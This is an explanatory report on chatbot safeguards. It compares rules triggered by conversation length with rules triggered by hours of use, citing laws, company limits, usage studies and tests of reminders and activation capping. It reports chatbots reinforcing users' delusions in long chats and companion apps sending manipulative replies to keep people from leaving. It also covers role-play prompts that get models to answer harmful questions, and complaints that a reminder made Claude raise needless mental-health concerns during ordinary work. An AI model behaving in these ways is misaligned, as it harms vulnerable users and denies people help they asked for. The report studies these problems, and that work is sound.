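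Some warnings don't require a clock. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking them, among other things, to keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently on the screen where users type. A permanent warning would avoid disputes about when an interaction begins or ends, though users might stop noticing a message that never changes.

### Limits that companies set themselves

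Microsoft used an explicit model degradation clock in February 2023, shortly after it began letting people try the new Bing chatbot. It limited users to five turns per session and 50 turns per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. Microsoft explained on its Bing blog that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context.

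The session limit had all the parts of a trigger, and they suited its purpose. It counted turns, took effect at five, and removed the text that Microsoft thought was causing the problem. The daily limit fitted the stated reason less well. If clearing the context solves the problem, a user's fifty-first turn of the day is no riskier than the first, provided it comes in a new session. In effect, the daily limit restricted how much a person could use Bing, though it measured use in turns rather than minutes.

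Within a few days, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and it raised them further over the following months. An advantage of company rules is that a company can change a limit as soon as a new model handles long chats better, without waiting for legislators to amend a statute. But it can also relax a limit because users dislike it, whether or not the model has improved.

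OpenAI announced break reminders for ChatGPT without saying how much use triggers one or what resets the count, so outsiders can't tell whether a user who opens a new chat every half hour would ever see a reminder. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, SB 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours for users OpenAI knows are minors.

In late 2024, Character.AI said it would notify users after an hour-long session. In October 2025, it announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection links the ban to several lawsuits, including one over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old. A ban removes the need for a time limit for minors, but it works only if the company can tell which users are minors.

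Meta has instead given parents controls over its AI chatbots on Facebook and Instagram, including daily time limits. The committee also lists OpenAI's parental controls, which let parents turn off memory and chat history. Turning off memory doesn't limit the length of a single conversation or the time a teenager spends chatting.

Anthropic has reminded Claude of its instructions based on the length of the conversation. According to Claude's published system prompts from late 2025, Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations, so Anthropic may add reminders to the end of a user's message. The prompts don't give the number of tokens or turns after which a reminder appears.

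Users don't normally see the reminder, but they noticed its effects. In 2025, some posted what they said was its text, which told Claude to avoid flattery, point out flaws in ideas and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. They complained that Claude turned cold partway through a conversation, or raised mental health concerns during ordinary work or fiction writing. The published prompts tell Claude to follow the reminders where they are relevant and otherwise continue normally. This should reduce such interruptions in a long coding session, for example, but Claude has to judge what is relevant.

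### The triggers compared

The New York, California and Washington laws described here set no threshold in tokens or turns, and neither do China's rules. MultiState's comparison of the state laws lists only intervals in hours. SB 1119's reference to "limits on multiturn conversations" comes closest, but it is optional and has no number. In the table, only Microsoft's old Bing limits have a published threshold in turns.

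| Rule | Unit and threshold | Reset | Audience | Response | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1702 | Start, then every 3 hours of "continuing" interaction | Not defined | All users | AI-status notice | None in the section |
| California, SB 243 | Every 3 hours of "continuing" interaction | Not defined | Known minors | Break reminder and AI-status notice | No reason given for 3 hours |
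| California, SB 1119, session limit (from July 2027) | 1 hour in a "single continuous usage session" | Not defined | Under-18s; all users if the company doesn't determine age | Session ends, unless a parent has changed the limit | Children's safety |
| California, SB 1119, daily limit (from July 2027) | 2 hours a day across one company's companion chatbots | Each day | As above | Chatting ends for the day, unless a parent has changed the limit | Children's safety |
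| California, SB 1119, memory clause (from July 2027) | No number; limits on multiturn conversations are one option | Not defined | Ages 16 and 17, if memory is on by default | Company's choice of guardrail | Preventing degradation of safety measures |
| Washington, HB 2225, all users (from January 2027) | Start, then every 3 hours of "continued" interaction | Not defined | All users | AI-status notice | Transparency |
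| Washington, HB 2225, minors (from January 2027) | Start, then every hour of "continuous" interaction | Not defined | Known minors; users of chatbots directed at minors | AI-status notice | Extra protection for minors |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Not in MultiState's comparison | All users | AI-status notice | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI |
| Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Every 3 hours | Not in MultiState's comparison | Minors | AI-status notice; in Oregon also a break reminder | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI |
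| Connecticut | Every 3 hours for adults, every hour for minors | Not in MultiState's comparison | All users | AI-status notice | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI |
| China, Article 18 | Every 2 hours of "continuous" use | Not defined | All users | Reminder about time spent | Preventing dependence and addiction |
| Bing chat, February 2023 | 5 turns a session, 50 a day | New topic; each day | All users | Context cleared; no more chat that day | Long sessions confused the model |
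| ChatGPT break reminder | "Long sessions"; no published number | Not published | All users | Break reminder | Helping users control their time |
| Character.AI, October to November 2025 | 2 hours a day at first, then a ban | Each day | Under-18s | Chat ends | Safety of minors |
| Claude long-conversation reminder | Conversation length; no published number | Not published | The model | Instruction reminder | Claude may forget its instructions |

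## How far apart do conversation length and time of use run in practice?

A safeguard that counts tokens and one that counts hours would take effect at similar moments only if people chatted at a steady pace in a single conversation, and many people don't. Someone may use a chatbot for three hours without putting 2,000 tokens in any one context. Pasting in a document can add 100,000 tokens in seconds.

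### A worked example

Suppose a user and a chatbot complete one exchange a minute, with 80 words in the message and reply combined. At 0.75 words per token, the transcript grows by about 107 tokens a minute and reaches 19,200 tokens in three hours. If they talk aloud at 150 words a minute without pausing, it reaches 36,000 tokens in the same time.

| Use | Time spent | Largest context |
|---|---|---|
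| One text chat at 80 words a minute | 3 hours | 19,200 tokens |
| One spoken chat at 150 words a minute | 3 hours | 36,000 tokens |
| Pasting in a 90,000-word book | Seconds | 120,000 tokens |
| Twelve separate 15-minute text chats | 3 hours | 1,600 tokens |

In the first and last rows, the user spends the same amount of time and exchanges the same number of words. The largest context differs by a factor of twelve only because the user in one of them kept opening new chats.

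A safeguard set at 50,000 tokens would start nearly eight hours into the text chat and just over four hours into the spoken one. It would start as soon as the user pasted the book, and it would not start in any of the twelve short chats.

At one exchange a minute, the model writes its sixth reply after six minutes and its fifty-first after 51. In Salmani and Lewis's tests with a persistent user, most of the drop in the safe-response rate had happened by the sixth reply. At the same pace, even an hourly notice comes after 60 exchanges. A three-hour reminder like those in New York and California comes after 180, more than three times as many as the tests covered.

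### How long real conversations are

Many real messages are much longer than the ones in this example. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. In the ChatGPT conversations, the average user message had 142 tokens and the average reply 1,230, so an exchange was about 13 times the 107 tokens assumed above. At that size, a conversation passes 19,200 tokens after 14 exchanges and reaches about 247,000 after 180.

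A typical exchange is probably shorter than that, because a few very long messages raise the averages. The collection also covers 95 languages, some of which need more tokens for the same content, and people may share their more substantial conversations. But a reply of 1,230 tokens is about 900 English words, and few users could read that much every minute.

Most conversations end long before any clock reaches a high count. The median in ShareChat is two exchanges. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses matched messages and replies from the same collection, gives a median of three for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one for Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of conversations in WildChat and over 90% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two other public datasets, contain fewer than 1,000 tokens. Most conversations in its own dataset have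 between 2,000 and 5,000, and some have more than 10,000. Conversations in developers' traffic are also mostly short. In the DeepSeek-R1 requests that *ServeGen* (2025) examined, only about 10% belonged to multi-turn conversations, which averaged 3.5 turns.

Companion apps have far more extreme cases. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) counted 531,044 conversations on the Chai app on one day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1%, or about 530 conversations, had more than 5,000. In *PIPPA* (2023), a set of Character.AI logs, the median conversation had 10 turns and the longest had 11,491. Both datasets are old, so they are better evidence that such conversations occur than of how common they are now.

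*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) suggests that some conversations of more than 700 turns may be long only because the user never opened a new one. Such a conversation could contain unrelated questions asked over a year, with little use on any one day.

### How quickly people reply

One exchange a minute is faster than usual. In one set of chat traffic, *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching* (2026) found a median gap of about 110 seconds between a user's requests. If every gap were that long, the sixth reply would come after 11 minutes, the fifty-first would come after about an hour and a half, and a three-hour conversation would have 98 exchanges. The real number would be lower, because a fifth of the gaps lasted more than six minutes and one in a hundred lasted more than 36.

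Those pauses also make time harder to count. The total for an evening could differ by an hour or more depending on whether a rule includes them.

With agents, the token count can rise while the user is barely present. The same study found a median gap of 8.5 seconds between requests in agent traffic, where software sends most of the requests. Three hours at that pace would produce about 1,270 requests, even if the user typed one instruction and left.

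*Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found pauses of up to several days within a single conversation. It also found conversations in which the first message filled the model's 8,192-token limit, much like the pasted book.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used household browsing records to measure how often people returned to the same ChatGPT conversation. It counted a new session whenever more than an hour passed before someone loaded the conversation again. The 263,008 conversations produced 409,133 sessions, or about 1.6 each, which shows that people often take a long break and then return to a context that is still there. The paper treated every conversation separately, so its figures can't show how often one sitting includes several chats.

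### How much people use chatbots in a day

The average ChatGPT user would rarely trigger a time limit. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that in mid-2025 over 700 million weekly users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 3.6 per user per day, counting days without use. The figures come from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study with OpenAI researchers. It found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations.

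A California legislative analysis put average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day, but use of companion chatbots varies widely. *RealCompanion* (2026) followed companion users for between 36 and 120 days, and they were active on 9 to 111 of those days.

### When both counts are high

The people most likely to be harmed may both have long conversations and spend many hours using chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people who had shown signs of delusional thinking in their chats and reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The longest conversation has 5,067 messages, but the median is only 14.

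So even these users mostly had short conversations, and more than half of the conversations ended before a safeguard starting at message 100 would have appeared. The mean is 82 messages, however, because a few very long conversations contain much of the text.

The pattern also differs from person to person. The heaviest user exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, an average of 208 a day. Those messages were spread over 984 conversations, with a median of 31 messages each. Another user had 323 conversations with a median of 106 messages, including the one with 5,067 messages. A third had 624 conversations over 1,006 days, and half of them had eight messages or fewer. A message limit on each conversation would affect the second user far more often than the third.

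For each person, Moore and colleagues report the number of days between the first and last message, not the hours of use. The logs of 11 people include timestamps, so someone could estimate their hours and compare the two clocks directly. The participants were a small group of volunteers who had been harmed, so their logs can't be used to estimate how many heavy users come to no harm.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, is the best-known case. In May 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that he talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. Fortune (2025) also reports 300 hours, and more than a million words of conversation.

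A million words is about 1.33 million tokens. Over 300 hours, that averages 56 words a minute, somewhat slower than the text chat in the worked example. But 300 hours in 21 days is more than 14 hours a day, so the total probably includes time when Brooks had the chat open but was doing something else. A notice after every three hours of use would have appeared about 100 times.

It is less clear how high a model degradation clock would have reached, because Fortune describes a single conversation and DT Next describes several. According to Fortune, Brooks broke free of the delusion with the help of Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the earlier exchanges. But Gemini is also a different model, so his recovery doesn't show that a new context alone would have been enough. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI. Brooks's claim that ChatGPT caused the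 delusion is an allegation.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents allege that by March 2025 he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past 2 a.m. They also allege that he went from a few dozen "chats" a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The last two figures are consistent if a "chat" means one message from Adam and the 650 includes ChatGPT's replies. He would then have sent about 325 messages a day, roughly 90 times the average for a weekly ChatGPT user.

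If the figures are right, Adam's use was well above the two-hour daily limit that California will apply to children from July 2027. It might still not have triggered a rule based on three continuous hours, because 3.7 hours could be two sittings of less than two hours each. Daily totals also don't show how long any one conversation was. OpenAI disputes liability for Adam's death, and the family's lawyer called that position disingenuous in an interview with PolitiFact.

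### Could reliance and weakened safeguards feed each other?

A person who relies on a chatbot may keep returning to the same conversation. As the conversation grows, the model may become less protective or more affectionate, which could make the person rely on it more and stay longer. Time of use and conversation length would then each increase the other, and a safeguard that reduced either might also reduce the other.

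There is some evidence for each step. DelusionEval found that affectionate and delusional replies became more common as real conversations grew longer. In the logs of the 19 users, Moore and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

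But someone who was already attached to the chatbot would probably both write romantic messages and keep chatting. Moore and colleagues say these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy engagement.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked more closely at who influences whom, in what appear to be the same logs. In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with each turn. A version in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

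The largest average influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones, which roughly tripled the odds that a reply would be delusional. But a single message's influence halved after about two and a half more replies, leaving only about 6% after ten. The overall influence could stay high only if new delusional messages kept arriving. This suggests that any such loop depends on what the two sides say, and that a long conversation about an ordinary subject, such as tax returns, would not start one.

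Mehta and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis shows which messages tend to come first, not what causes them. A week without sleep, for example, could make the user's messages more delusional and also draw worse replies from the chatbot. Their study is about delusions, so it doesn't test whether the user became more reliant or spent more hours chatting.

The logs give weak evidence against a simple version of the loop, in which reliance steadily makes conversations longer. If that were happening, each person's longest conversation should come late in their history. For 12 of the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, it came in the first half, assuming the scale that Moore and colleagues use runs from earliest to latest. The conversation with 5,067 messages came in the first 2% of that user's history. The evidence is weak because some users may have switched to shorter chats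 after reaching a length limit or beginning to recover.

An experiment would be the best test, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to vary a chatbot's behaviour to see whether people become deluded. Researchers could instead test added protection by randomly giving half of a group of adult volunteers a chatbot that receives hidden instruction reminders in long conversations, and the other half the ordinary version. If the reminders made replies safer and those users later spent fewer hours chatting and reported less reliance, that would support the claim that weakened safeguards increase reliance. To test whether heavier use weakens safeguards by lengthening conversations, researchers could limit daily time for a random half of volunteers and check whether their conversations became shorter and the replies safer.

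Timestamped logs could provide weaker evidence sooner. A loop would be more plausible if unsafe replies on one day predicted more hours of use the next, even after accounting for the user's earlier habits and distress.

### Memory, compaction and voice

Persistent memory gives short conversations some of the effects of a long one. In the example with twelve 15-minute chats, 300 words of stored notes would add 400 tokens to each context. The largest context would still be only about 2,000 tokens, even though the twelfth chat could begin with personal details from the previous eleven. The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory was on by default and stored information about Adam's personality and beliefs.

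Users can also carry a chatbot's personality into new conversations themselves. One person in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations and kept refining it. Others invented rituals to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. A new conversation would reset the token count for these users, even though they were trying to restore the old context.

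Compaction lowers a conversation's token count while the person's hours of use keep rising. If all of Brooks's 1.33 million tokens had been in one conversation with a 200,000-token window, the product would have had to summarise or cut the text at least six times, or about once every 45 hours at his average pace.

Voice makes tokens a less reliable guide to time. The spoken chat in the worked example uses almost twice as many tokens per minute as the text chat, but only because the speech is continuous. Someone who leaves voice mode open while cooking may use very few tokens in an hour. Some models also process audio directly instead of a transcript, so word count is no longer a good estimate of token count. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people with the engaging voice chatted for longer each day than text users, so switching to voice can change the hours as well as the tokens per hour.

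## Do the responses set off by these triggers work?

Some responses aimed at the model work in tests. Instruction reminders slow drift, and limits on a model's internal activations reduce harmful replies. But researchers have mostly measured these effects in role-play and on short prompts, not in long chats with distressed people. There is even less evidence on responses aimed at the user. No published trial seems to have tested break reminders or repeated AI-status notices in a chatbot, although several laws already require one or both.

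### Instruction reminders

If the model's original instructions have lost influence because so much text now follows them, repeating them close to the latest message should help.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, a panel of models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, and the ratings were added into a score from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student had almost stopped behaving like someone with ADHD.

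In the other conversations, the researchers inserted a hidden message that affected only the student's next reply. Some conversations had a message after each of turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, a message appeared only when the score had moved more than about four points from its starting level. The table shows how much the messages slowed the decline after turn 8.

| Hidden message | Fixed schedule | Only after detected drift |
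|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22% | 27% |
| Full description of the character, repeated | 35% | 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviour that had changed | Not tested | 87% |

The content of the message mattered much more than its timing. Waiting for drift had no clear advantage over the fixed schedule, partly because a detector can act only after drift has happened. The detector also sent more general reminders, typically four or five per conversation compared with three on the fixed schedule. A simple count may therefore be good enough for deciding when to remind a model, while a detector is more useful for deciding what the reminder should contain.

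The effect also wore off quickly. The score barely changed over the four turns after a general reminder, but it fell by about five points over four turns without one, though that figure includes the steep early decline. A single reminder late in a long chat would probably do little. Even with the most effective messages, the average score fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found a smaller benefit. Their models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers restated the customer's goal as a reminder at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift as the difference between the model's next-token predictions and those of GPT-4.1. Drift levelled off even without reminders, but reminders lowered the estimated level at which it settled by about 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.4 to 17.6. For some models, drift resumed a few turns after a reminder.

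Neither experiment measured safety. A model that stops playing a student with ADHD may be returning to its usual manner, whereas a model that starts endorsing a user's delusions is moving away from it. Reminders might work better or worse against the second kind of drift than against the first.

These responses can also make a chatbot suddenly less friendly, as some Claude users complained in 2025. A general instruction to avoid flattery and watch for mania applies to every later reply, even when nothing has gone wrong. Given the 87% result, a short correction of one specific problem might work better and change the tone less, but Leins and colleagues did not measure how their messages affected real users.

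### Restarting, compacting or switching models

Nobody seems to have tested restarting a conversation as a safeguard, but Nicholls and colleagues' simulated chat with Lee, the man who came to believe that reality was a simulation, gives an idea of the effects. GPT-4o gave much riskier answers after the whole chat than with no history, so a restart would have made its next answer safer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were more protective with the history, probably because it contained signs of illness, which a restart would have removed.

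A restart also makes someone in distress explain everything again, and they may leave out the most important part. Compaction avoids some of this, but the summary may keep the user's false belief, which the chatbot had been encouraging, and lose the warning signs. Tests of compaction have measured answer quality and whether the model still follows instructions, but not how safely it treats a person in crisis.

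Routing passes the conversation to a different model, usually a more cautious one, and can keep the full context. The experiment with Lee happens to resemble this, because each tested model took over a chat that an earlier version of GPT-5 had begun. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant stayed safe, so routing can work late in a conversation if the new model handles the inherited history well. However, the experiment used only one transcript, and no real user experienced the switch.

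A real user might find the change painful. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder and more distant, the user felt rejected, manipulated and something like grief, despite having always known that it wasn't human. This is a single anonymous account of an update, but routing could cause the same change of manner mid-conversation, perhaps just after the user has said something painful.

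### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described how its safety summaries carry warning signs from one chat into later ones. The summaries are short, factual notes about earlier parts of a user's conversations, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, for instance in deciding to withhold harmful details. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

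OpenAI tested its updates on risks that became clear only across several conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again doesn't say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. If they are relative, ChatGPT gave the intended response in at most 72% of the self-harm tests and 66% of the harm-to-others tests before the updates, since a rate can't exceed 100%. If they are in percentage points, the maximums are 61% and 48%. The test cases were deliberately difficult. OpenAI had also trained the model to use such context more carefully, so the notes may not account for the whole gain.

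In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that wrongly records suicidal intent might make ChatGPT overcautious in unrelated chats. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

Signs of risk trigger a safety summary, regardless of how many tokens or hours someone has used. Someone who mentions suicide in the first message can get one, but 300 hours of spreadsheet work should not trigger one. The summaries also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a person who has gradually stopped seeing friends and talks to ChatGPT all evening might never say anything that prompts one.

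### Limiting drift inside the model

Lu and colleagues tested a response that needs no count either. Their method, *activation capping*, stops a model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the direction they had found:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the set of activations at one layer of the model, v is the assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along that direction, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the limit is 10, the formula adds 3 along the assistant direction when the model is at 7 and changes nothing when it is at 12. Lu and colleagues applied this at every token, in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. They set the limit close to the assistant's average position.

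They then gave the models 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it, such as an extremist. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. The models they studied had complied with 65% to 89% of such prompts without capping, so roughly 26% to 35% would still succeed with it. Capping did not lower scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths or emotional intelligence.

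The result may be slightly optimistic because Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests. The prompts were also short role-play attacks. For long emotional conversations, they give only individual examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retells one in which a simulated user in distress, by turn 16, no longer wants to talk to anyone else and asks whether it can be just the two of them forever. By then, the uncapped model had drifted far from its assistant range, while the capped one had stayed within it.

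Capping leaves the conversation intact and does nothing while the model is behaving normally, so it should be less likely than a scripted reminder to make the chatbot seem suddenly cold. The emotional intelligence scores are mildly reassuring, but they don't measure how a lonely person would feel about the capped replies. Only someone who runs the model can cap its activations, so a small company that uses a commercial model through an API would have to rely on reminders or restarts.

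### Break reminders

OpenAI has published no figures on whether ChatGPT's break reminders lead people to stop. Users can ignore the prompt and keep chatting, as iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT Adds Break Reminders and Safer Mental Health Responses* notes. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), OpenAI judges its success by return visits, not session length. Return visits wouldn't reveal much about the reminders, since a user who dismisses one and a user who takes a break may both return the next day.

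Similar prompts in other products have had small effects. TikTok tested a prompt shown to teenagers after 60 minutes of use, according to documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company that became public in 2024. Average use reportedly fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In 2015 the gambling researchers Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-ups that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. After a plain message, 0.67% of players stopped, compared with 1.39% after a fuller message that added, among other things, that few people play for so long.

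Chatbots differ from slot machines and video feeds. Someone who has just finished a task may be quite willing to stop, but a companion chatbot can argue against leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested replies to users' goodbyes, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", that were modelled on the replies of real companion apps. It reports that manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A pop-up suggesting a break is unlikely to counteract a message like that. Stopping the chatbot from sending such messages may do more than improving the pop-up.

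Reminders tied to long sessions may also miss some of the people they are meant to help. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, those who were dependent on chatbots reported using them several times a day. How often people used chatbots and how their use had changed over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length.

### Repeated notices that the chatbot is not human

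Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is an AI may not work and may do harm. Their paper is an opinion piece based on earlier research, and they did not run a trial of the reminders.

The notices are based on the assumption that people will become less attached if they remember they are talking to a machine. But people in relationships with chatbots generally know this already and become attached anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users in online discussions described conversations with a chatbot as emotionally important even though they knew it was artificial.

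A notice might even strengthen the attachment. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo believes many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer. A teenager afraid of gossip at school might read "you are talking to an AI" as reassurance that it is safe to say more. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) reports that Campos-Castillo also sees a privacy risk, because companion apps don't have the legal confidentiality of a therapist.

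The most serious concern is for isolated users. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may find it painful to be told every few hours that it isn't a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the worst case, a notice could add to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They mention a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide, though this doesn't show that a notice contributed to the death. They present the danger as a possibility that needs research.

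They expect notices to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they want researchers to work out when a product should send a notice and when it should hold one back. A product that sends notices at a fixed three-hour interval can't make that choice.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but others have argued for more frequent notices. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, by the research institute Data & Society, recommends replacing one-time notices with regular, accessible ones. The institute also wants "time-based downshifts", in which a chatbot becomes less emotionally engaging as use goes on.

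Experimental evidence also suggests that knowing a partner is an AI can hold back closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers online with a partner whose replies came from either a person or a language model. In emotional conversations, the model created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human.

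But these participants were meeting a stranger and had only the label to go by. A companion user who sees a notice after three hours learns nothing new from it. The experiment supports a clear notice at the start, especially for anyone who might be misled, but provides little evidence about repeated notices. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have the better argument for doubting that repeated notices help people who already know they are talking to a chatbot, though the harm they describe is still a hypothesis.

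### Hard time limits

The trial by Zhao and colleagues, which removed AI assistants for two weeks, is the closest test of a hard limit. The break slightly reduced loneliness. Participants also had more social interactions each day than the one-day group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Their working time did not change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% mixed or worse interactions.

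Two weeks after the break, participants who had taken it reported spending less time with AI than the other group. But the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups, so the lasting change may have been more in what people remembered or reported than in how much they used AI.

The trial only weakly supports a limit of one or two hours a day. It blocked more than thirty AI assistants, whereas a limit on one company's chatbot lets users move to another. Participants also agreed to the break and were paid for it. A teenager who reaches a limit in the middle of an argument with a parent might switch apps, or be left alone at a bad moment.

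How people spend the freed time probably matters too. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting another student every day, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, though the chatbot relieved negative mood more than journaling did. A limit that suggests messaging a friend might therefore help more than one that just closes the chat, but nobody has tested this, and the suggestion offers little to someone who has no friend to message.

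Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that parents, not governments, should set time limits because families and children differ. None of the trials compared limits set by parents with limits set by law, so they don't settle this question.

### When a response for one side affects the other

A break reminder normally leaves the model's context unchanged, so someone who stops at midnight and reopens the same chat at breakfast returns to all of the earlier messages. The break may still help indirectly, because a rested user might write a calmer message, and Lu and colleagues found that the latest message strongly predicts how assistant-like the next reply will be. But any concessions the model made the night before are still in the context. To address both user exposure and model degradation, a product would have to pair the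 break with a reminder to the model, a switch to another model or a fresh context.

Restarting a chat probably does little to reduce a user's reliance. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress grew over a month of short, separate chats, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats made little difference to most results. The trial didn't test forced restarts in long conversations, which might frustrate some users enough to make them leave. The Reddit user whose companion turned cold did stop using it completely, but felt a sense of loss.

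Changing how the model behaves looks like a more promising way to reduce reliance. In the same trial, chatbots designed to seek a relationship increased all the measures of attachment, including how much people wanted to discuss their problems with the chatbot between sessions. Everyone had the same schedule, so the difference came from the model's manner rather than extra hours of use. But attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking versions, so making a very effusive companion slightly less warm could leave attachment unchanged or even increase it.

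## Can one trigger serve both purposes?

One trigger could cover both weakening safeguards and long hours of use only if conversations grew at a steady pace and both counts reset at the same time. Ordinary chatbot use meets neither condition. Two separate rules fit the evidence better, although a daily time rule alone works better than one would expect from the arithmetic.

### The condition for a single trigger

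Let n* be the context length, in tokens, at which a model's safe-response rate falls below a chosen floor. Let T* be the number of minutes of use after which a safeguard for the user is due, and r the average number of tokens a conversation gains per minute. One threshold can stand for both when

n* = r × T*

and when whatever resets one count also resets the other.

Suppose n* is 50,000 tokens and T* is two hours. A conversation reaches both thresholds at the same time if it grows by about 417 tokens a minute. A text chat at the 107 tokens a minute assumed earlier takes almost eight hours to reach 50,000 tokens, and continuous speech takes just over four. A chat with one exchange a minute, each of the average size in Yan and colleagues' ChatGPT conversations, takes 36 minutes. A trigger set at 50,000 tokens would fire within half an hour of the two-hour mark only if r stayed between 333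 and 556 tokens a minute, and all three rates fall outside that range.

A product could measure each user's rate and adjust the threshold, but measuring the rate requires timing the user, so the product could use the time directly.

The value of n* also depends on the model and the floor. In DelusionEval, the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm fell from 70% to about 59% with 350 more messages. A floor of 60% puts n* within those 350 messages, but the test never reached n* for a floor of 50%. GPT-4o was below both floors from the start. A model that becomes more protective as a chat grows, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with Lee, has no n* in that test.

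T* is a choice that lawmakers or companies make about people, because studies of chatbot use don't show where harm begins. If a new model doubled n*, T* would have to double too under the equation, even though the users hadn't changed.

Even if r were constant, one trigger would not be enough, because the two clocks reset at different times. Someone who opens a new chat every c minutes never builds a context longer than r × c, however many hours they spend chatting. A night's sleep ends the day's use but doesn't shorten the conversation.

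Using the same unit for both counts doesn't make them a single trigger. Microsoft's session and daily limits for Bing both counted turns, but they had different thresholds and resets.

### Four users to test the rules on

Five kinds of rule are possible: time alone, length alone, two separate rules, one rule that fires when either count is reached, and no count at all. Four invented users help to compare them:

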